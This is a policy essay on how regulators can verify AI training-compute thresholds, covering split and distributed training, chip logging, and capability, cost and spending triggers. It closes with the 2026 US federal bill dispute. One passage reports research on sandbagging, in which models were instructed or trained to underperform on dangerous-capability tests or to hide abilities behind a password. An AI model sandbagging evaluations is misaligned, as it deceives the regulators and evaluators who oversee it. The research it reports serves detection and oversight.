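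A developer may also train one model using several suppliers. If it uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP at one cloud company and 5 × 10^24 at another, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but neither supplier sees a run that large. Using several suppliers need not be suspicious. Anthropic, for example, rents from more than one company. A regulator could add the records together, but only if suppliers reported use below the threshold and identified the customer in the same way.

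Heim and colleagues think the number of suppliers a developer would need limits this problem. If the threshold lies just above existing models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten suppliers to keep each share below the threshold. The argument is reasonable for models far above a threshold, but it does not help with the EU limit when a model's total is only slightly over 10^25.

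About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would also need other countries' cooperation or the power to enforce EU law abroad. They consider a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company for usage data and submits it as evidence. This would help an honest developer support its figure, but would do less to uncover an undeclared run because the developer would choose which cloud companies to ask.

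Confidentiality is a problem even within one country. Usage records can reveal when a company is preparing a new model, and some cloud companies compete with their customers. Heim and colleagues also describe conflicts between US and European privacy law, and the risk that governments would use the scheme to obtain commercially or strategically valuable information. They suggest that cloud companies could keep the detailed records themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers better, but cloud companies would have a financial interest in not reporting the customers who pay them.

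### One training run at several sites

Training has usually required many chips in one place, because they constantly exchange updates to the model. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. A developer could use these methods for a good engineering reason, for example if no single site has enough electricity. The methods would also make a training run harder to find with a register of large clusters.

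Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines this problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation. The paper's model starts with the number of operations the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency factor:

equivalent compute = operations performed × efficiency

The result is the compute that would produce the same training progress in one data centre. Efficiency is the product of several factors, one for each source of loss. The groups of chips' copies of the model diverge when they exchange updates less often, compression makes the updates less accurate, and averaging updates from many groups is less effective than training together. A fourth loss applies if the developer also splits the model between sites. With invented factors of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.6 for the first three, efficiency is 0.56, so 10^25 operations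 achieve about as much as 5.6 × 10^24 in one place. Rahman makes a further deduction when limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model than is ideal for that amount of compute.

The laws count operations performed, so this inefficiency doesn't lower the model's legal total. A distributed run of 10^25 FLOP reaches the EU threshold even if the resulting model is no better than one trained more efficiently with 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It is hard for the regulator to find all the sites and show that they worked on the same model.

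Rahman concludes that distributed training could in principle exceed every existing threshold while each site stayed below the registration limits others have proposed. It would also cost considerably more than ordinary training, which Rahman thinks makes it unattractive to developers at present. This is a reason to design registers carefully, but it is not evidence that any company has trained a model this way to avoid a law.

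The calculations extrapolate far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run with the main method used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 groups of chips. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but acknowledges that the exact values are substantially uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP.

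Its main proposal for registers is to measure clusters by memory as well as speed. Memory limits how large a model a site can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Rahman would register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in speed or in memory (1,280 gigabytes). The 16-H100 threshold comes from a proposed international agreement to restrict large training runs, and in speed it is more than 6,000 times lower than the executive order's threshold. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Such a low threshold may suit a treaty that bans large runs, but it would be hard to justify for the EU and American laws, which only impose duties on those runs.

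Rahman also recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting sites at short notice. A training run spread across many sites needs more equipment, buildings and staff, so it leaves more purchases to trace and more people who could report it.

### Logging on the chips

The most direct remedy would be for chips to log their own activity. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which chips do this, regulators regularly inspect the logs, and someone tracks the chips through the supply chain so that none go missing. This could reveal understated figures and undeclared runs, whether the developer or a cloud company owned the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a related design, in which a separate processor produces receipts for each workload and can confirm that a chip was idle or offline.

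Neither system is ready for regulators to use. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for Shavit's proposal was not yet available and would require a worldwide effort by governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers. In May 2026, Rahman reported that two related mechanisms, location checks and time-limited licences built into chips, did not exist on current hardware. Engineers could add them to older chips only if those chips already had suitable firmware (built-in control software). Companies will keep using their existing chips for years, so logs from new chips would cover only part of their capacity.

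Sensors outside the chips might avoid that delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses using them to estimate total activity, together with rerunning part of a declared workload to check that it took the stated amount of compute. The method depends on protecting the sensors from tampering, and developers are likely to resist it because it would give inspectors access to sensitive work.

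Governments and chip makers have made more progress on tracking where chips are. In late 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Congressional leaders have also agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill had not yet become law when that report was published.

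The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. The March 2026 committee version that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It requires a way to verify whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, and would accept periodic audits in place of a technical mechanism. That could help keep a register of foreign clusters accurate, but a chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is serving users, training an undeclared model or standing idle.

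## Rules that depend less on an exact figure

Until chips can keep trustworthy logs, lawmakers can write rules that depend less on the compute figure. A rule can refer to what a model can do, what it cost to train or which company made it. The regulator then has to establish that fact instead, often with evidence that the developer holds.

### Designation by capability

The EU already has a rule that can cover models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

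A provider that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore gains less from staying under the threshold. The Commission could designate its model without showing that the figure was wrong, and the 30% margin would not matter. But without the presumption, the Commission would have to make the case itself, using evidence about the model's abilities. Designation helps little with a model that a company uses only internally.

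Under one criterion in the annex, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Customers are easier to count than training operations because contracts and invoices record them, but a model that anyone can download may have few registered users.

The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. If the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a typical model trained with 9 × 10^24 is unlikely to match them. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is therefore most useful for a model that is far more capable than its compute suggests, such as a small model trained on the outputs of a very strong one.

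### Benchmark triggers

Legislators could make a capability rule more predictable by naming a test and a score. The regulator would then need only the model and the test, and would not have to know how much computation went into teacher models, merged versions or synthetic data.

Test scores also have a margin of error. Suppose a law covers models that answer at least 70% of 200 questions correctly. A model whose true ability is exactly 70% will usually score between 64% and 76%. With 1,000 questions the range narrows to about 67% to 73%, but a model near the limit could still fall on either side. The score also depends on how long the model may work on each answer and which tools it can use, so a developer and a regulator could honestly get different results from the same parameters.

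A developer can also make a model do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed models including GPT-4 to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. In both cases, a regulator that saw only the test results would have underestimated what the models could do.

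Auditors have some ways to detect deliberate underperformance on a benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), found that further training on a few good answers was often enough to restore a hidden ability. This method works only if the auditor can train the model. Auditors can also compare official test results with the scores developers advertise to customers, but internal models have no advertised scores. A rule based on benchmark scores removes most of the compute accounting, but the regulator still needs access to the developer's systems.

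### Cost triggers

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A developer can calculate such a cost by multiplying chip-hours by a price, without needing to know utilisation or the number format.

The amount of computation that a given sum buys is uncertain. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, while a price of $2 per chip-hour gives $14 million. A cost threshold meant to match a compute threshold could therefore be wrong by a factor of two from the start. The match would also change over time as prices changed. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the same money would buy nearly three times as many operations after three years.

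Companies that own their chips do not pay a market price, and their accounts spread the cost of the chips over several years. Spreading it over four years instead of six makes the annual cost 50% higher. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using cloud prices, though someone still has to choose a fair price for each type of chip.

Measuring cost instead of compute also leaves open which work counts toward a model. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 left out research and experiments, as most FLOP counts would. A developer that wrongly excludes a training stage will understate both the cost and the compute.

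Lawmakers who want to limit both compute and cost have to decide whether a rule applies when a model exceeds either limit or only when it exceeds both. SB 1047 required both. A model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $169 million at $2 per chip-hour but only $84 million at $1. At the lower price, it would have fallen below the cost limit and the bill would not have applied, even if the operation count was accurate. If exceeding either limit is enough, an honest mistake in one figure matters less. However, the two figures are not independent checks, because both can come from the same chip-hour records.

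### Duties on companies and model families

SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that already meet the compute test. It spares small companies the heavier duties but doesn't make anyone's compute count easier to check. Revenue could not replace the compute test, since many supermarkets and banks also earn more than $500 million a year.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating AI companies based on triggers such as annual spending on AI research and development. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that many risks come from how a company works as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models, rather than from the properties of one finished model.

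A trigger based on a company's annual spending would remove more of the verification problem than any of the other triggers. Suppose the limit is $1 billion a year. At $14 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run at the EU threshold would cost 1.4% of that amount, so there would be little point in arguing over whether one model was 10% below the threshold. The company also couldn't avoid the rule by splitting the work among several models.

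The regulator would have to check the spending instead. Financial auditors know how to do that, but "AI research" is less clearly defined than revenue. A company could record the same engineer's salary as research or as product development, and a group with many subsidiaries could divide the spending among them. Disputes over this would mostly affect companies whose spending is close to $1 billion.

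A trigger based on spending would also miss a small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply. Once a company is covered, someone must still decide which of its models need a full risk assessment. Applying the duties to every model would be wasteful, while applying them only to the most capable ones would bring back the problem of measuring capability.

Duties could also apply to a model family, meaning a base model and everything built from it. A regulator would need to know which models were built from which, but would not have to decide whether three versions of a base model are legally one model or three. Comparing parameters can often show that one version was built from another, but a model distilled from another may share no parameters with it.

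### What the critics and defenders disagree about

If every developer published an exact, audited count, people could check the figures, but that would not answer the main objection in Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly.

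Defenders of compute thresholds assume that more compute generally produces a more capable model. Hooker cites cases in which smaller models beat larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. By the standard formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. That is still a serious exception, and it came within a year of Falcon's release. It weakens the case for a fixed compute threshold more than the case for comparing models of the same generation.

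The next premise is that a more capable model is more dangerous. Critics point out that harm also depends on what a model was trained to do and who can use it. A small model specialised in biology could be more dangerous than a large general one. Heim and Koessler largely accept this, since they want to use compute only as a first filter. Some developers of large, harmless models would then face an unnecessary assessment. The filter would also miss a dangerous small model, and no adjustment to the compute count would catch it without also covering many harmless models.

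Heim and Koessler argue that a high threshold spares small developers and can be applied before training. These practical points are harder to answer. Hooker accepts some use of compute but prefers thresholds that change over time and combine compute with other indicators of risk.

Critics also warn that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. This is partly a verification problem, as when a company labels part of its training as data production, and better definitions and audits would help. But if a developer actually uses less compute to get an equally capable model, its declared figure is correct, and the objection is again about the figure's relevance. Heim and Koessler reply that less compute usually means a weaker model, but distillation and reinforcement learning have made that less dependable.

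The objections to the relevance of training compute are convincing against any law that treats a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP as safe and one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as dangerous. They are much weaker against a law that uses a compute threshold as a first filter, provided the regulator can also act on models below the threshold.

### The federal dispute of November 2026

The same arguments are now part of the debate over federal law. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework for regulating advanced AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI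 or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

A draft bill followed. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represented the framework's proposals. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes duties to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. In narrowly defined emergencies, the department could ask a federal judge to halt a model.

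David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft on 17 October in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his claim that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. News coverage, including Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), also reported that Anthropic had decided to postpone training its next model. Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies but proposes no specific thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para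 frenar la IA de frontera*. The 10^25 figure in the dispute comes from the June framework and from Sacks's account of the draft bill.

Sacks replied the same day. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers. In the post that OhmyNews quotes in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he adds that a start-up fine-tuning an open model of that size would "presumably" take on all the duties, and he accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using regulation to hold back competitors.

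He may be right about start-ups, depending on whether the final text keeps the framework's money test. The table applies three rules to invented developers.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | 10^25 alone | SB 53's heavier duties | June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 10^27 | $20 billion | $8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New, well-funded laboratory | 5 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
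| Start-up with its own model | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $60 million | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up fine-tuning an open model | 3 × 10^25, nearly all by the original developer | $5 million | $10 million | Only if the original training counts | No | No |

Neither start-up is covered, because of the money test. Without that test, Sacks's objection would be right about the first start-up and might be right about the second. His word "eventually" is also partly justified, because more companies will pass $500 million as AI revenue grows. A large company that fine-tunes an open model could already be affected if the law counted the original developer's compute toward that company's total.

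Sacks's figure of 10^27 for frontier training compute is hard to check because the leading developers do not publish their totals. His point would hold even if the true figure were 3 × 10^26, which is still 30 times the proposed threshold. OhmyNews, which sides with him, argues that a threshold of 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies.

A threshold higher than 10^25 FLOP would make verification harder. If a leading model took 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, its developer would have to understate the total by only 14% to report 9.5 × 10^26 and fall below the higher threshold. To fall below 10^25, it would have to leave out more than 99% of the work, which even a crude check should detect. A low threshold makes the leading companies easy to identify and leaves the doubtful cases among smaller ones. The money test can then remove most of those, using financial accounts instead of operation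 counts. For verification, Anthropic's combination of the two tests is better designed than a single high threshold, though this does not answer the criticism that the company would benefit from its own rules.

In the longer term, Amodei would prefer rules that rely less on compute. Diario TI reports that he would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds, and would block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Officials would then have to judge what counts as "much more capable" and find out how a company was using a model it had not released.

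He welcomes OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a step towards a common measure of capability. Perplexity would be closer than a FLOP count to what scaling laws describe, and an evaluator could measure it directly. But the result depends on which text is used and on whether the model saw that text in training. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

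Evidence about capability can be as hard to obtain as evidence about compute. The same article, citing TechCrunch, says the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's capability progress had nearly doubled over the past year, but that the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

Any number in the law will also need updating. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework called for a review at least once a year and an eventual move to capability criteria, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft bill for giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also override state laws such as SB 53, only Congress could strengthen those rules.

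Two members of the House introduced the competing FRONTIER Act in July. The lawyer Charlie Bullock notes that it gives the regulator much more power to write rules, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The act's full licensing scheme applies only above very high limits on revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. An early critic objected that the regulator could move those limits. An official who can raise an outdated threshold can also lower it to reach a company that the government dislikes, so Congress would have to restrict how far and on what grounds the regulator could change it.
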